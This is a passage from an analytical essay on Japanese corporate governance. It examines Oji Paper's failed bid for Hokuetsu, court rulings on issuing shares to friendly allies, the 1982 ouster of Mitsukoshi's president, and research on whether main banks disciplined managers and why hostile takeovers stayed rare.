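The second part of the decision was new, because it required a board to justify the issue even if keeping control was not its main purpose. The Tokyo District Court rejected this general rule in 2004, partly because it conflicted with directors' freedom to choose the buyers (Shimizu and Igi, *The Nireco Poison Pill*, 2007). *「著シク不公正ナル方法」と第三者割当増資* (2006), a Keio University case note, describes a ruling in which the judges assumed that managers wanted to dilute a shareholder and stay in control, but still let the issue stand because the company had a reasonable business plan that needed the money.

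Boards were less free to issue shares to allies when they could not point to such a plan. In 2005 the internet company Livedoor bought 35 percent of Nippon Broadcasting, a radio company. The board decided to give its ally Fuji Television rights to new shares amounting to 1.44 times the existing total, which would have cut Livedoor's stake to 17 percent. The courts blocked the issue. The main reason, as Shimizu and Igi summarise it, was that shareholders choose the directors, so directors should not use new shares to decide who owns the company. The courts still allowed for emergency defences against a bidder who would clearly harm the company, such as a greenmailer.

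### Oji's bid for Hokuetsu

A year later Oji Paper, Japan's largest paper maker, bid for Hokuetsu, the sixth largest. Some of Oji's machinery was nearly due for scrapping, and Hokuetsu was planning to install new equipment at its modern mill in Niigata. Oji proposed a merger privately in February or March 2006 and formally on 3 July.

On 21 July Hokuetsu announced that it would issue 50 million new shares to the trading company Mitsubishi Corporation at ¥607 each. Hokuetsu's president, Masaaki Miwa, met Oji's side two days later and turned the merger down. Oji published its proposal the same day, and on 1 August it announced a tender offer (a public offer to buy shares directly from their owners), according to The Japan Times' *Lessons from a paper chase* (2006).

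The allotment raised about ¥30 billion. Euromoney's *Hostile bid subverts Japanese politeness* reports that Hokuetsu's shares were trading at ¥635. Mitsubishi therefore paid 4 percent less than the market price.

Mitsubishi ended up with 24.4 percent of Hokuetsu, according to The Japan Times Weekly's *Oji gives up takeover bid* (2006). Van Schaik gives 30.5 percent, which is probably the new shares as a percentage of those outstanding before the issue. If so, Hokuetsu had about 164 million shares before the issue and 214 million after it.

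Oji said it would spend at least ¥80.66 billion on a 61 percent stake. If that means 61 percent of the original 164 million shares, Oji was offering about ¥800 each, a quarter more than the market price in July and a third more than Mitsubishi paid. Those 100 million shares would have been only about 47 percent of the enlarged company. Oji was aiming for just over half, so it presumably already owned a few percent.

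Nippon Paper, the industry's second-largest company, then bought 8.8 percent of Hokuetsu. It had an obvious motive, since the merger would have made its largest competitor even larger. A court can stop a company from issuing new shares unfairly, but Nippon Paper needed nobody's permission to buy existing ones.

Oji's president, Kazuhisa Shinoda, said on 29 August that the bid was likely to fail. By the time it closed on 4 September, shareholders had offered Oji only 5.3 percent of the shares.

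### Why the bid failed

Van Schaik estimates that friendly shareholders held 40 to 50 percent of Hokuetsu by the end. If they held 40 percent, Oji needed about five-sixths of the other shares to own half the company. If they held 50 percent, Oji could not win at any price unless a friendly shareholder sold.

Mitsubishi and Nippon Paper together held about a third of the company. That leaves only 7 to 17 percent for Hokuetsu's main bank and business partners, so most of the friendly block had been acquired less than two months earlier. Without the two large purchases, Oji would have faced a block of perhaps 10 to 20 percent, and an offer well above the market price would have had a reasonable chance of succeeding.

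The 5.3 percent does not show that everyone else preferred independence. Shinoda had virtually conceded a week before the offer closed, so the remaining shareholders had little reason to accept the offer. Some who wanted to sell may have done so on the stock market, possibly to Nippon Paper. Foreigners owned about a quarter of Hokuetsu, and most of their shares evidently did not go to Oji either.

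The Japan Times blames Oji's cautious approach. Oji held months of private talks, following the usual Japanese practice of building agreement first, and this may have given Hokuetsu time to find Mitsubishi. Fujishima (藤島, 2007), in *「製紙攻防」が意味するもの*, a note for the Daiwa Institute of Research, agrees that Oji was too timid. He thinks the merger made good sense for the industry and that Oji should have used investors' approval of it to press a hostile bid to the end. This criticism is persuasive for the months before 21 July. After that, most of the important votes belonged to companies that did not mainly want a higher share price, and investors' approval could not change their minds.

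Hokuetsu also campaigned among its employees, the local government and nearby businesses. Institute for PR's *Hokuetsu Paper Mills* credits this campaign with winning the support the company needed, but it describes a communications firm's work for Hokuetsu. The campaign may have kept some local shareholders loyal or made it easier for Mitsubishi to stand firm, but it could not have replaced a third of the votes.

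This defence cost Hokuetsu's other shareholders money. If Oji had bought 100 million shares at ¥800, the sellers would have received about ¥17 billion more than at the July market price. Hokuetsu would also have raised about ¥10 billion more by selling its new shares at ¥800 instead of ¥607. However, Oji had not published an offer when the board agreed to issue those shares, and bidders usually pay extra for control.

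The merger's failure may also have harmed the industry. An editorial in The Japan Times Weekly (2006) warned that Oji would now replace its own machines, that other companies would probably follow, and that the result could be too much paper, which Oji had wanted the merger to prevent. The Shashi's *Defending self-reliance against Oji Paper’s hostile tender offer (2006)*, however, stresses Hokuetsu's ties to its region, customers and workers. An outside shareholder would gain little from those ties unless they made the company more profitable.

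### Would a court have stopped Hokuetsu?

Puchniak and Nakahigashi (2018) write in *The Enigma of Hostile Takeovers in Japan* that Hokuetsu's defence appeared to be a clear breach of takeover law. They find it remarkable that nobody sued, not even the foreign shareholders.

Hokuetsu's board was probably thinking about control when it decided to issue the new shares. It announced the allotment 18 days after Oji's formal proposal, before Hokuetsu's president had given an answer. The new shares increased the total by 30 percent. Within the same few weeks, the board also adopted a poison pill, a plan to dilute a bidder by giving other shareholders cheap new shares.

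But Hokuetsu, unlike Chujitsuya and Inageya, could argue that it issued the shares to raise money. Mitsubishi paid real money for them, at a small discount. Hokuetsu was planning its new equipment before Oji approached it, and the plan was part of what attracted Oji. The Japan Times Weekly also describes the alliance with Mitsubishi as previously planned. A judge who followed the Miyairi Valve decision could easily have found that raising money was the main purpose. The breach therefore looks less clear than Puchniak and Nakahigashi suggest.

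Later decisions show how unpredictable such cases can be. On 10 February 2022 the Osaka High Court allowed an allotment that formed part of a business alliance. According to a Keio University case note (2025), the court found that one purpose was to dilute a particular shareholder's stake, but allowed the issue because the company also had a specific need for the money. A week later the Nagoya District Court found another company's allotment grossly unfair, according to a case note by Niisato (新里, 2023).

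### Why it was safer to build the block earlier

A company that places its shares with allies when it faces no raider, as Toyota did from 1966, largely avoids this legal risk. There is no dispute over control for a court to examine, and probably no shareholder with enough at stake to sue. If the allies buy existing shares, there is also no new share issue for a court to stop.

Even an unfair share issue is hard to undo once it is complete. Matsunaka notes that a lawsuit to prevent an issue becomes pointless once the shares exist, so shareholders have to seek an emergency order beforehand. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that unfairness alone did not make an issue invalid. A raider who arrives years later therefore has to accept the friendly block. Shuwa could win only because it went to court before the two supermarkets had exchanged shares.

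A late defence also depends on finding a willing ally. Hokuetsu needed one with ¥30 billion to spend, and was lucky that a competitor of Oji's also wanted to buy shares. Chujitsuya and Inageya issued shares to each other, and since neither brought in new money, they could not justify the issue as fundraising. The carmakers of the 1960s had time to approach many possible shareholders and continue if some refused.

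The main advantage of waiting is that nobody has to tie up money in a defence the company may never need. A new issue can also be cheaper for the ally. Mitsubishi paid less than the market price for its Hokuetsu shares, whereas Yowa's rescuers had to pay a price that raiders had driven up. But a block built this late does not discourage a bidder from starting. Oji could see that Hokuetsu had few committed shareholders, and it went ahead with its bid.

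Boards can now also respond to a hostile bid with a poison pill. According to *Beyond Anglo-American Models* (Iida 2025), courts are likely to stop a pill that directors use on their own authority, but much less likely to stop one that shareholders have approved. If a company's allies hold a large block of its shares, they can supply many of the votes it needs. Otherwise, it has to persuade the investors who are deciding whether to sell to the bidder.

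## Mitsukoshi in 1982: who could still remove a manager

On 22 September 1982 the board of Mitsukoshi, Japan's most prestigious department-store chain, dismissed its president, Shigeru Okada. His own directors and senior figures in the Mitsui group forced him out, though these were the people who protected a president from everyone else. No raider had bought Mitsukoshi's shares, and outside shareholders played no visible part.

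### What Okada had done

Okada had run Mitsukoshi for ten years, according to Time's *Mitsukoshi ousts the boss*. The scandal that ended his tenure began with an exhibition of ancient Persian treasures at the main store. A craftsman from Yokohama went to see it and recognised some of his own work. Sayle (1982) reported in *A matter of principle* that by November experts had identified 41 of the 47 pieces as fakes.

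Other disclosures concerned Okada himself. He had charged the store's delivery contractor for parking and made suppliers pay for alterations to Mitsukoshi's premises. An aide had padded contractors' bills and used the rebates for building work at Okada's house. Mitsukoshi also held a large stock of goods it could not sell, many of them from businesses run by Okada's companion, Michi Takehisa.

The criminal case concerned illegal commissions that Mitsukoshi paid to Takehisa's import shop. The courts put the damage to the company at ¥1.57 billion. In 1997 the Supreme Court upheld Takehisa's prison sentence of two and a half years, according to The Japan Times' *Obituary Michi Takehisa* (2009). Okada died during his own appeal, and the charges against him lapsed.

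People who did business with Mitsukoshi had known about some of this for years. Yamato Transport, its delivery contractor, gave up its decades-old contract with the store in 1979. The Fair Trade Commission opened a case that year over Mitsukoshi's treatment of its suppliers. The case ended in June 1982 with an order that the company accepted. The board therefore had at least three years' warning, but it did not act until the weeks after the Persian exhibition, when the damage to the store's reputation had become impossible to hide.

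The stolen money alone might never have led to the manager's removal. Time describes Mitsukoshi as a $2.4 billion company. If that figure is annual sales, the stolen ¥1.57 billion was about a quarter of 1 percent of it at the exchange rate of the time. An outside shareholder would have struggled to notice the theft in the accounts.

### The vote

Japanese accounts usually credit Goro Koyama, a former president of Mitsui Bank and an outside director of Mitsukoshi, with organising Okada's dismissal. He had the support of other senior figures in the Mitsui group. At the board meeting, Tadayoshi Sugita, one of Okada's senior executives, proposed the motion. All sixteen of the other directors supported it. Okada's astonished question, "Why?", became famous in Japan.

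The law made it much easier for a board to remove a president than for shareholders to remove a director. Under the Commercial Code of the time, shareholders needed two-thirds of the votes cast at a meeting to remove a director in the middle of a term, while a board could remove a president by a simple majority of the directors present. The board also didn't need shareholders' approval to remove a president or a representative director, meaning a director with the power to act for the company. Mitsukoshi's own chronology records that its board dismissed Okada from both positions.

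The directors had waited so long partly because Okada had appointed some of them himself, which was normal. A Japanese president chose the candidates for the board, and friendly shareholders elected them by proxy (Sase, 2003, *The Irresponsible Japanese Top Management Under the Cross-Shareholding Arrangement*). A director who criticised the president without support from colleagues was likely to lose his seat at the next election. In a 1990 survey of nearly 2,000 large companies, about 91 percent of directors were company men, so most had spent their careers working for the people they were supposed to supervise.

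Koyama's involvement probably changed that calculation, because the friendly shareholdings protected Okada only while the Mitsui companies and their bank wanted him to stay. Without their support, he could not count on their proxies to punish a director who voted against him. Each director also had less reason to fear being the only one to do so.

Sayle, writing weeks after the vote, thought that shareholders counted for little in Japanese companies, least of all in choosing executives. He was right about outside shareholders. He also thought that Okada's real offence in Japanese eyes was letting down the organisation, through the unsold stock and the harm to its name, more than his private life or foreign bank accounts. That explanation fits the timing. The Mitsui companies shared a name and reputation with the store, so they had a reason to act that was unrelated to the return on its shares.

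Boards removed other powerful men in similar ways. In July 1992 the board of the newspaper company Sankei ousted its chairman, Shikanai, a former banker who had married into the family that led the Fuji-Sankei media group. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that he resigned the next day as head of the 100-company group and as chairman of its television and radio companies, whose directors were about to meet. He called the vote illegal.

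Even owning a company did not always protect a manager from removal. Daiei, the retailer that had bought Shuwa's shares in Chujitsuya, later ran into serious financial trouble. To keep its lenders' support, its board forced its founder, Nakauchi, out of his remaining posts and withheld a retirement bonus of ¥2 billion, according to Just Food's *Japan Daiei founder ousted by board in bid to keep creditors happy*, which calls him the majority owner.

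### The bank in place of the stock market

Many economists have argued that Japan could do without hostile takeovers because a company's main bank routinely replaced bad managers. The best-known version of this argument is Masahiko Aoki's *Contingent Governance of Teams* (1994).

Aoki starts from the difficulty of rewarding people who work as a team. Suppose ten employees share their company's profit equally, and nobody can tell who contributed what. An employee whose extra effort earns the company ¥100 receives ¥10. If the least he would accept for that effort is ¥30, he won't make it, although the team as a whole would gain a net ¥70. All ten reason the same way, so the company does badly.

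One remedy is to threaten the whole team with a large loss if results fall below a certain level, so that each member works harder to avoid it. The threat has to come from somebody outside the team, because the members would not impose the loss on themselves. Aoki gives this job to the bank.

While the company does well, it pays the bank a fixed amount, and the insiders keep the remaining profit and stay in control. If results fall below the agreed level, the bank takes control and decides whether the company is worth rescuing. If it is, the bank puts in money and takes charge of the reorganisation, and the old managers can expect to lose their posts. If results are worse still, the bank closes the company, and the employees lose the value of skills that are useful only there.

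On this account, the friendly block is part of the design because it keeps raiders out. Employees who expect to stay for life will learn skills that no other company wants, but they would be foolish to do so if a raider could buy the company in a good year and dismiss them. Insulating managers from shareholders is therefore useful, provided that the bank really does step in when the company has a bad year.

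The main bank also handled much of the company's everyday banking, so it could see cash running short before the annual accounts came out. Other lenders could follow its lead and save the expense of checking on the company themselves. In exchange, the main bank was expected to carry more than its share of the cost of a rescue.

The Mitsukoshi case only partly fits Aoki's theory. A banker led the manager's removal, but he acted as a director and a senior figure in the group, and a scandal prompted it. Aoki's theory is about companies in financial trouble, and testing it requires evidence from many of them.

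### Did presidents lose their jobs when companies did badly?

In *Appointments of outsiders to Japanese boards* (1994), Steven Kaplan and Bernadette Minton studied 119 of the largest Japanese industrial companies during the 1980s. After its share price had done poorly, a company was more likely to appoint both directors who had previously worked for a bank and directors who had worked for another company. It was also more likely to appoint a former banker after making a loss.

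The newcomers did more than give advice, since top executives were considerably more likely to leave in the year an outsider joined the board. Bankers mainly joined the boards of companies that borrowed heavily, belonged to a group or had concentrated shareholders. After these appointments, performance stabilised and improved a little, on average. Some of that improvement would probably have come anyway, since companies often do better after a terrible year.

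In *Firm performance, corporate governance, and top executive turnover in Japan* (1995), Jun-Koo Kang and Anil Shivdasani studied the turnover of presidents at 270 companies between 1985 and 1990. A Japanese president normally retires after a few years and becomes chairman, which is not evidence of discipline. Kang and Shivdasani therefore separated these routine successions from cases in which the president left without the usual seat on the board.

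Such departures were more likely when a company earned less than others in its industry, when its shares did badly and when it made an operating loss. Industry-wide trouble made no difference, which suggests that presidents were judged on their own performance rather than on conditions outside their control. Companies with a main bank showed a stronger link between poor earnings and dismissal, and were more likely to bring in a successor from outside.

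Kaplan then compared the two countries in *Top Executive Rewards and Firm Performance* (1994), using the same 119 Japanese companies and 146 large American ones. He measured how much executives' pay and job security depended on share returns, earnings and sales. The two groups were similar overall, but Japanese executives suffered more than Americans when the company made a loss and less when its shares did badly.

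These results show that a Japanese president could not do as he liked. But Kaplan found that Japanese executives were more exposed to losses and less exposed to disappointing share prices. A loss threatens a lender, whereas a disappointing share price mostly hurts shareholders, so this is what one would expect if the people who could remove executives were mainly worried about loans.

A bank has no reason to intervene in a company that earns a small, steady profit and pays its interest on time, even if the company could earn twice as much. The block of friendly shareholders keeps out anyone who could profit by running it better. Pickens complained of this kind of waste at Koito, which he said sold lamps to Toyota too cheaply. Even if he was right, Koito could still have been an excellent borrower.

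A bank has even less power over a company that has repaid its loans, as many of Japan's best companies had by the 1980s. The bank could then threaten managers only with its 5 percent of the votes, and the other friendly shareholders had no tradition of voting against managers.

### What a lender wants from a manager

A bank that does step in may also prefer plans that make the company worth less on average. Suppose a company owes its lenders 60 and must choose between two plans. The safe plan makes the company worth 100 for certain. The risky plan makes it worth either 180 or 30 with equal probability, an average of 105. Lenders receive at most the 60 they are owed.

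| Average value of | Safe plan | Risky plan |
|---|---|---|
| The whole company | 100 | 105 |
| The loans | 60 | 45 |
| The shares | 40 | 60 |
| A bank with all the loans and 5% of the shares | 62 | 48 |

The risky plan is better for the company as a whole and much better for shareholders, but the bank much prefers the safe one. Its shareholding does little to change this, because it would need 75 percent of the company's shares to be indifferent between the plans. Even a bank that had made only a quarter of the loans would need almost 19 percent, and the law allowed it to hold no more than 5 percent.

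*An International Perspective of Corporate Groups and Their Prospects* (Yafeh, 2003) cites work by Yafeh and David Weinstein showing that members of bank-centred groups chose low-risk investments. Yafeh and Weinstein attributed this to the excessive influence of the group's bank and other creditors. Other researchers have treated this caution as a benefit, because employees with company-specific skills valued the safety. Both views can be true, but an outside shareholder can reduce risk more cheaply by owning shares in many companies.

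Morck and Nakamura tested the bank's motives in an earlier paper, *Banks and Corporate Control in Japan* (1999). They also studied when bankers joined boards, but separated companies inside the bank groups from those outside. Banks acted mainly in the short-term interest of creditors when dealing with companies outside the groups, and tended to prop up troubled companies inside them. Neither approach maximizes a company's value, so Morck and Nakamura concluded that bank oversight was no substitute for other ways of controlling managers.

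This is consistent with Kaplan and Minton's finding that bankers arrived after bad results, but the two papers differ on what the arrival meant. A banker who dismisses the president, cuts spending and secures the loan will look like a disciplinarian in the statistics, and may also benefit shareholders. Kaplan and Minton found only a modest improvement in performance, which fits either interpretation. Kang and Shivdasani give the defenders a stronger argument in *Does the Japanese Governance System Enhance Shareholder Wealth?* (1996). Share prices tended to rise when companies announced that they had forced out a president or chosen an outsider to replace him, so investors expected to gain from the change.

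In Aoki's theory, the bank must be willing to close hopeless companies, or its threat isn't credible. But Joe Peek and Eric Rosengren found in *Unnatural Selection* (2005) that Japanese banks in the 1990s were more likely to give extra credit to companies in poor condition, especially when the bank itself was short of capital. If a bank stopped lending, the borrower would default and the bank would have to report the loss. Ricardo Caballero, Takeo Hoshi and Anil Kashyap estimated in *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (2008) that by the early 2000s about 30 percent of listed companies in the industries they studied depended on this kind of help.

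### Was the main bank anything special?

Yoshiro Miwa and Mark Ramseyer, who also dispute whether the keiretsu were real groups, reject the theory. In *The Myth of the Main Bank* (2002) they argue that "main bank" was just a name for whichever bank had lent the most. Any large lender monitors its borrowers and will sometimes rescue one if that looks cheaper than a bankruptcy. They find no evidence that Japanese banks promised to do more than this, or that they did.

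*Who Appoints Them, What Do They Do?* (2005) offers a more mundane explanation for the bankers on company boards. It suggests that companies hire retired bankers much as they hire retired officials, for their knowledge and contacts. The study examined the 1,000 largest listed companies from 1986 to 1994. Companies that borrowed heavily, or had little property to offer as security, tended to appoint bankers. Construction companies that sold to the government tended to appoint retired officials. Companies with more outside directors did no better than the rest, in the boom or in the slump that followed.

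That explains well who sat on boards in an ordinary year. It explains less well why bankers were more likely to arrive after losses, and why top executives were more likely to leave in the same year. A company that wanted a banker only for his contacts would have no particular reason to part with its president when the banker arrived. Yafeh, who is sceptical of most claims about the groups, still finds much evidence that main banks disciplined managers and restructured operations at distressed firms, but only limited evidence that the groups themselves played any special role.

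Dan Puchniak made a different reply in *Perverse Main Bank Rescue in the Lost Decade* (2007). He argues that ordinary lenders would have abandoned hopeless borrowers in the 1990s, when rescues were ruinously expensive. Many main banks kept rescuing them, which he takes as proof that main banks faced unusual pressures. This is persuasive evidence that the main bank relationship existed, but it hardly suggests that main banks were good monitors. It is also not decisive, because Peek and Rosengren's explanation, that weak banks were hiding their losses, would apply to weak banks anywhere.

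If a company made heavy losses and owed a great deal of money, its lenders could end its president's career, whether they acted from a special duty or from ordinary self-interest. Much of this dispute therefore has little bearing on who could dismiss a president. It matters more for the claim that Japan could safely do without takeovers. That claim depends on banks having done more than protect their own loans, and the evidence that they did is weak.

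### Who watched the bank?

A main bank was itself a listed company, and its clients held its shares. The other Sumitomo companies, for instance, held about a fifth of Sumitomo Bank. The presidents whom the bank was supposed to discipline therefore helped elect its directors. Sase describes banks and their clients exchanging blank proxies before each other's annual meetings, so that each management could fill in the other's votes.

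The law did little to restrict this exchange. Since 1981 a company has been unable to vote its shares in another company that owns more than a quarter of it. But the cap on bank shareholdings kept a bank's stake in a client far below that level, so the client could still vote its shares in the bank. Sase calls the rule ineffective because stakes above a quarter were rare.

A client also had little to gain by using its votes against the bank, since it would have been challenging its largest lender over a holding of perhaps 1 percent. Morck and Nakamura think that main-bank managers became entrenched themselves, partly through political connections.

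Dai-Ichi Kangyo Bank shows how bad the result could be. In 1969 Kaoru Inoue, the chairman of one of its predecessors, enlisted a powerful sokaiya, Rikiya Kijima, to stop a merger with Mitsubishi Bank. The merger failed, and Inoue owed Kijima a favor. After Kijima died in 1993, his disciple Ryuichi Koike asked the bank for money. It eventually lent him ¥46 billion without enough collateral, and according to Sase nobody at the bank objected. The amount lent was almost thirty times the damage at Mitsukoshi, though the bank did not necessarily lose all of it. A criminal investigation exposed the affair in 1997.

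Yoshihiko Kawamura, the president of the trading company Itoman, had come from its main bank, Sumitomo Bank, to turn the company round. Under him, Itoman put huge sums into property and overpriced art. The board dismissed him in January 1991, after the scandal had become public. Sumitomo could hardly judge him independently, because it had supplied him.

Hashimoto (橋本)'s *最近の銀行不祥事件をめぐって*, an essay on bank scandals after the bubble burst, covers Itoman and cases involving Fuji Bank and the former Mitsui and Saitama banks. Hashimoto asks why nobody inside the banks stopped their senior managers in time, and he blames a culture that gave internal control little weight. Mitsukoshi's directors faced the same question before 1982, but a bank had no main bank of its own to send someone like Koyama.

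Large individual shareholders were no better placed. In 1991 the largest individual shareholder of both Dai-Ichi Kangyo Bank and the Industrial Bank of Japan was Nui Onoue, a speculator then accused of using forged certificates of deposit. She needed credit far more than she needed the banks to be well run. An official at a bank that had given her "large" loans told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the bank had thought her a trustworthy client.

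Paul Sheard's *Reciprocal Delegated Monitoring in the Japanese Main Bank System* (1994) offers a more hopeful answer. Each large bank was the main bank for some companies and a minor lender to many others. If it failed to monitor its own clients, other banks that had relied on its judgement would lose money on their loans and could refuse to trust it again. The Ministry of Finance supervised all the banks and could reward a cooperative one with permission to open branches.

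This might work when one bank is careless and the rest are sound. It offers little protection if all of them have lent too much against land, as they had by 1990, because a bank that exposed another would then put itself at risk. The ministry had its own reasons to avoid a panic. Both safeguards also deal more with bad loans than with how well managers run their companies.

Outside shareholders eventually got a remedy that friendly shareholders could not vote down. In a derivative lawsuit, a single shareholder sues directors on the company's behalf for the harm they have done to it. From October 1993 the filing fee was a flat ¥8,200, however large the claim. Shareholders had been filing about ten such suits a year, but in 1993 they filed 30, according to Sase, 23 of them in the last three months. A successful suit makes directors pay damages to the company, but it does not change who chooses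 the next president.

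## How much of the protection came from the shareholdings

Japan adopted rules for takeover bids in 1971. Over the next two decades bidders reported only three bids, while American regulators received reports of 1,032 between 1985 and 1990. Iwai, who gives both figures, attributes the difference to cross-shareholdings. But Japanese companies also had unusual boards, different takeover law and, in the late 1980s, very expensive shares, any of which could have kept bidders away.

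### What the takeover counts measure

The counts of 3 and 1,032 cover every tender offer, including friendly ones, so comparing them overstates the number of American raids, but the gap is still very wide if only hostile bids count. Puchniak and Nakahigashi write that buyers completed only two bids in Japan under the 1971 rules, which lasted until 1990, and that both were friendly. For the United States, they cite a count of 85 hostile bids in 1988, of which 27 succeeded. They count no successful hostile takeovers in Japan in any year up to March 2018.

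Japanese companies completed about 2,000 mergers and acquisitions in 1985, and for most of the 1980s they made more deals than American companies, relative to the number of companies in each country. Most of these deals must have been small, since the comparison looks very different in Iwai's figures for their value.

| Country | Completed deals, 1985–1989, relative to stock-market value (%) |
|---|---|
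| United States | 41.1 |
| United Kingdom | 18.7 |
| Japan | 3.1 |
| Germany | 2.3 |

Germany had even less takeover activity than Japan, but it is a poor comparison because a typical listed company there, as in most countries, has a controlling shareholder, which rules out a hostile bid. Only about a tenth of the companies listed in Tokyo have had a controlling shareholder in recent decades. In this respect Japan resembles the United States and Britain, where hostile bids were common, so their absence in Japan needs another explanation.

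Counts of tender offers also leave out most of Japan's raiders, who bought their shares in other ways. Puchniak and Nakahigashi describe several large hostile purchases every year from the late 1970s until the stock market crashed in 1990. None of the raiders removed the managers, but many made money through greenmail.

A friendly majority stops a raider who wants control, but a greenmailer can still profit if friendly shareholders are willing to buy the greenmailer's shares. Koito's friendly shareholders were not willing. Greenmail therefore put pressure on managers but gave them no reason to run their companies better. If anything, it gave them a reason to place more shares with friendly shareholders.

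### Meetings, dividends and managers' goals

Shareholders who could not sell to a raider could still try to change a company by voting, but they seldom succeeded. Ikeda, Inoue and Watanabe (2017) note in *Enjoying the Quiet Life*, a study of companies listed in Tokyo, that Japanese managers rarely fail to get their own board candidates approved.

Annual meetings gave outside shareholders little chance to press their case. In the 1980s and 1990s most large companies held their meetings on the same day in late June, so someone with shares in ten companies could attend only one. A typical meeting ended within about half an hour. Koito's five-hour meeting in 1990 was a rare exception. Holding meetings on the same day also hindered sokaiya, but many companies paid sokaiya to cut short other people's questions.

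Managers who already held most of the proxies could win without silencing anyone. If they still paid for silence, they were presumably afraid of embarrassment, which friendly votes could not prevent. The shareholdings decided the result of the meeting, and the sokaiya and the crowded calendar protected managers from having to explain themselves.

Dividends are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Miyajima and Kuroki (2005), in *The Unwinding of Cross-shareholding*, write that stable shareholders allowed companies to pay steady dividends regardless of profits. Suppose a company pays ¥5 a share whether it earns ¥10 or ¥50. An outside shareholder who wants more of the ¥50 has to win a vote, and the stable shareholders can defeat the motion, as they did when Pickens asked for a higher dividend. However, companies in many countries avoid changing their dividends every year. Investors may also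 have tolerated low dividends in the 1980s because share prices were rising fast.

The 1988 survey of managers' goals is also ambiguous. Capital gains for shareholders were a main goal for 2.7 percent of the Japanese companies and 63 percent of the American ones, but for only 10.6 percent of the 123 European ones, which were mostly Italian and German. Managers outside a keiretsu could evidently also take little interest in the share price.

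The European companies cared about return on investment, which 64 percent of them chose, compared with 78 percent in America and 36 percent in Japan. Japanese managers were more interested in growth. When they considered entering a new business, 69 percent rated the market's growth potential as very important, while 42 percent gave return on investment that rating. Growth creates senior posts to promote employees into, so these answers fit companies run by career employees at least as well as companies protected by friendly shareholders.

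### Boards, disapproval, law and price

Puchniak and Nakahigashi think that career employment may be at least as important as any other reason for the lack of hostile takeovers. Large companies recruited their core staff from universities, implicitly promised them a job until retirement and promoted the most successful to the board. It was hard to move to a similar job elsewhere, so a director's future depended on one company. The banks, insurers and manufacturers that owned the shares also had boards of career employees. In this account, directors resisted raiders partly out of loyalty to their colleagues, and the shareholders sympathised.

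Career employment explains why Japanese directors wanted to resist takeovers better than it explains how they managed to. American managers also wanted to keep their jobs, but many lost them because their shareholders sold to a bidder. A Japanese board that opposed a bid still needed shareholders who would refuse to sell. Career employment may help explain why the friendly shareholders did refuse. If so, it helped make the shareholdings effective and is not an alternative explanation for the protection.

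Social disapproval could have stopped bids before they began. In a 2006 survey, 77 percent of Japanese executives said they would not consider a hostile takeover. Companies in the same industry are often the most natural bidders, so this attitude would have removed much of the threat. But a newspaper reported the survey a week after Oji's failed bid for Hokuetsu closed, and some of the executives may have expected to lose. Oji was the largest company in a traditional industry, and disapproval had not stopped it from bidding.

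Puchniak and Nakahigashi also cite the loyalty of stable shareholders as evidence of a culture opposed to takeovers. But a theory based on shareholdings predicts the same loyalty, so the loyalty isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

Takeover law probably mattered less. The 1971 rules followed the American ones, and Iwai considers them at least formally neutral. But courts let many companies issue shares to their allies during takeover fights. Puchniak and Nakahigashi say that so few cases reached the courts that bidders could not tell which defences were legal, which may have discouraged bids.

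Managers could lose in court and still keep a raider out. After judges blocked Nippon Broadcasting's defence against Livedoor in 2005, the company's largest friendly shareholder bought more of its shares. Another friendly company borrowed Nippon Broadcasting's shares in Fuji Television, the asset Livedoor mainly wanted. Livedoor sold its stake that April for a small profit. Most companies also did not rely on poison pills. Even in 2011, when the usual Japanese version was most popular, only 20 percent of companies listed in Tokyo had one.

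High share prices are a good explanation for managers' protection during part of the period, because a raider would have had trouble finding a bargain. Miyajima and Kuroki say that Japanese shares were relatively expensive for foreign investors during the bubble of the late 1980s, and the Nikkei index of leading shares ended 1989 at 38,915.

By April 2003 the index had fallen to 7,607. According to one 2001 estimate, 13 percent of the non-financial companies on the Tokyo exchange were trading for less than the liquidation value of their assets. Some were probably worse bargains than they looked, because a buyer would have struggled to dismiss career employees and sell the assets. Even so, high prices cannot explain why hostile bids kept failing after the crash.

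### What happened when the friendly blocks shrank

The years after 1990 come closest to an experiment, because shares became cheap and friendly blocks shrank while career employees still ran most boards. Using stock-exchange data, Puchniak and Nakahigashi put stable holdings at 66.1 percent of market value in 1985, 53.5 percent in 1997 and 32.9 percent in 2006. Miyajima and Kuroki use a narrower measure, which fell from 45.8 percent in 1987 to 27.1 percent in 2002. Foreigners' share of the market rose from about 4 percent in 1990 to 22 percent in 2004.

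If friendly majorities had been the only obstacle to hostile bids, some should have succeeded by the mid-2000s. In 2000 Yoshiaki Murakami's investment firm bid for Shoei at 40 percent above the previous year's market price but received only 6.5 percent of the shares. A series of larger bids in the middle of the decade also failed.

However, the national averages overstate how much protection likely targets had lost. Miyajima and Kuroki found that the companies that sold their bank shares tended to be profitable, to raise money easily on the capital markets and to have many foreign shareholders already. Less profitable companies with poorer access to the markets tended to keep their cross-shareholdings. The banks sold the shares that were easiest to sell and kept those of companies for which they were the main bank.

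According to research by Gen Goto, which Puchniak and Nakahigashi cite, most of the decline in friendly shareholdings took place at the largest companies. Smaller companies, which are easier to buy, kept relatively large friendly blocks. This helps to explain why companies gave up protection just as the threat of takeovers was growing, since those that gave it up were often the ones that needed it least.

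A block could also grow again quickly, as Hokuetsu's did during Oji's bid. Hokuetsu's employees, the courts and national attitudes to takeovers were the same before and after its allies bought their shares, so the case is unusually good evidence that the shareholdings themselves mattered.

Bull-Dog Sauce's defense against a takeover bid in 2007 is harder to explain by shareholdings alone. Steel Partners, an American investment fund, made an offer for the company. The board responded by proposing to give every shareholder the right to three new shares for each one they held. The fund would receive cash instead of new shares, which would reduce its voting power. Holders of 83.4 percent of all votes supported the plan, and the Supreme Court allowed it.

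Bull-Dog's shareholders agreed to spend about $19 million of the company's money to weaken a bidder that most of them evidently did not want to sell to. The level of support was far above the average level of stable holdings in the market. Bull-Dog may have had an unusually large block of friendly shareholders, but Goto's research suggests that Japanese shareholders without business ties to a company often support its managers as well.

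How much of the protection came from the shareholdings depends on the period and the company. At Koito, friendly shareholders held a majority, which was enough to defeat any bid. Many companies were in a similar position until the 1990s. Where friendly shareholders own a third, managers also need an ally with money, a favourable court or the goodwill of ordinary shareholders. Puchniak and Nakahigashi's emphasis on culture is more convincing for these later cases than for the earlier ones.

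### Were the keiretsu a fable?

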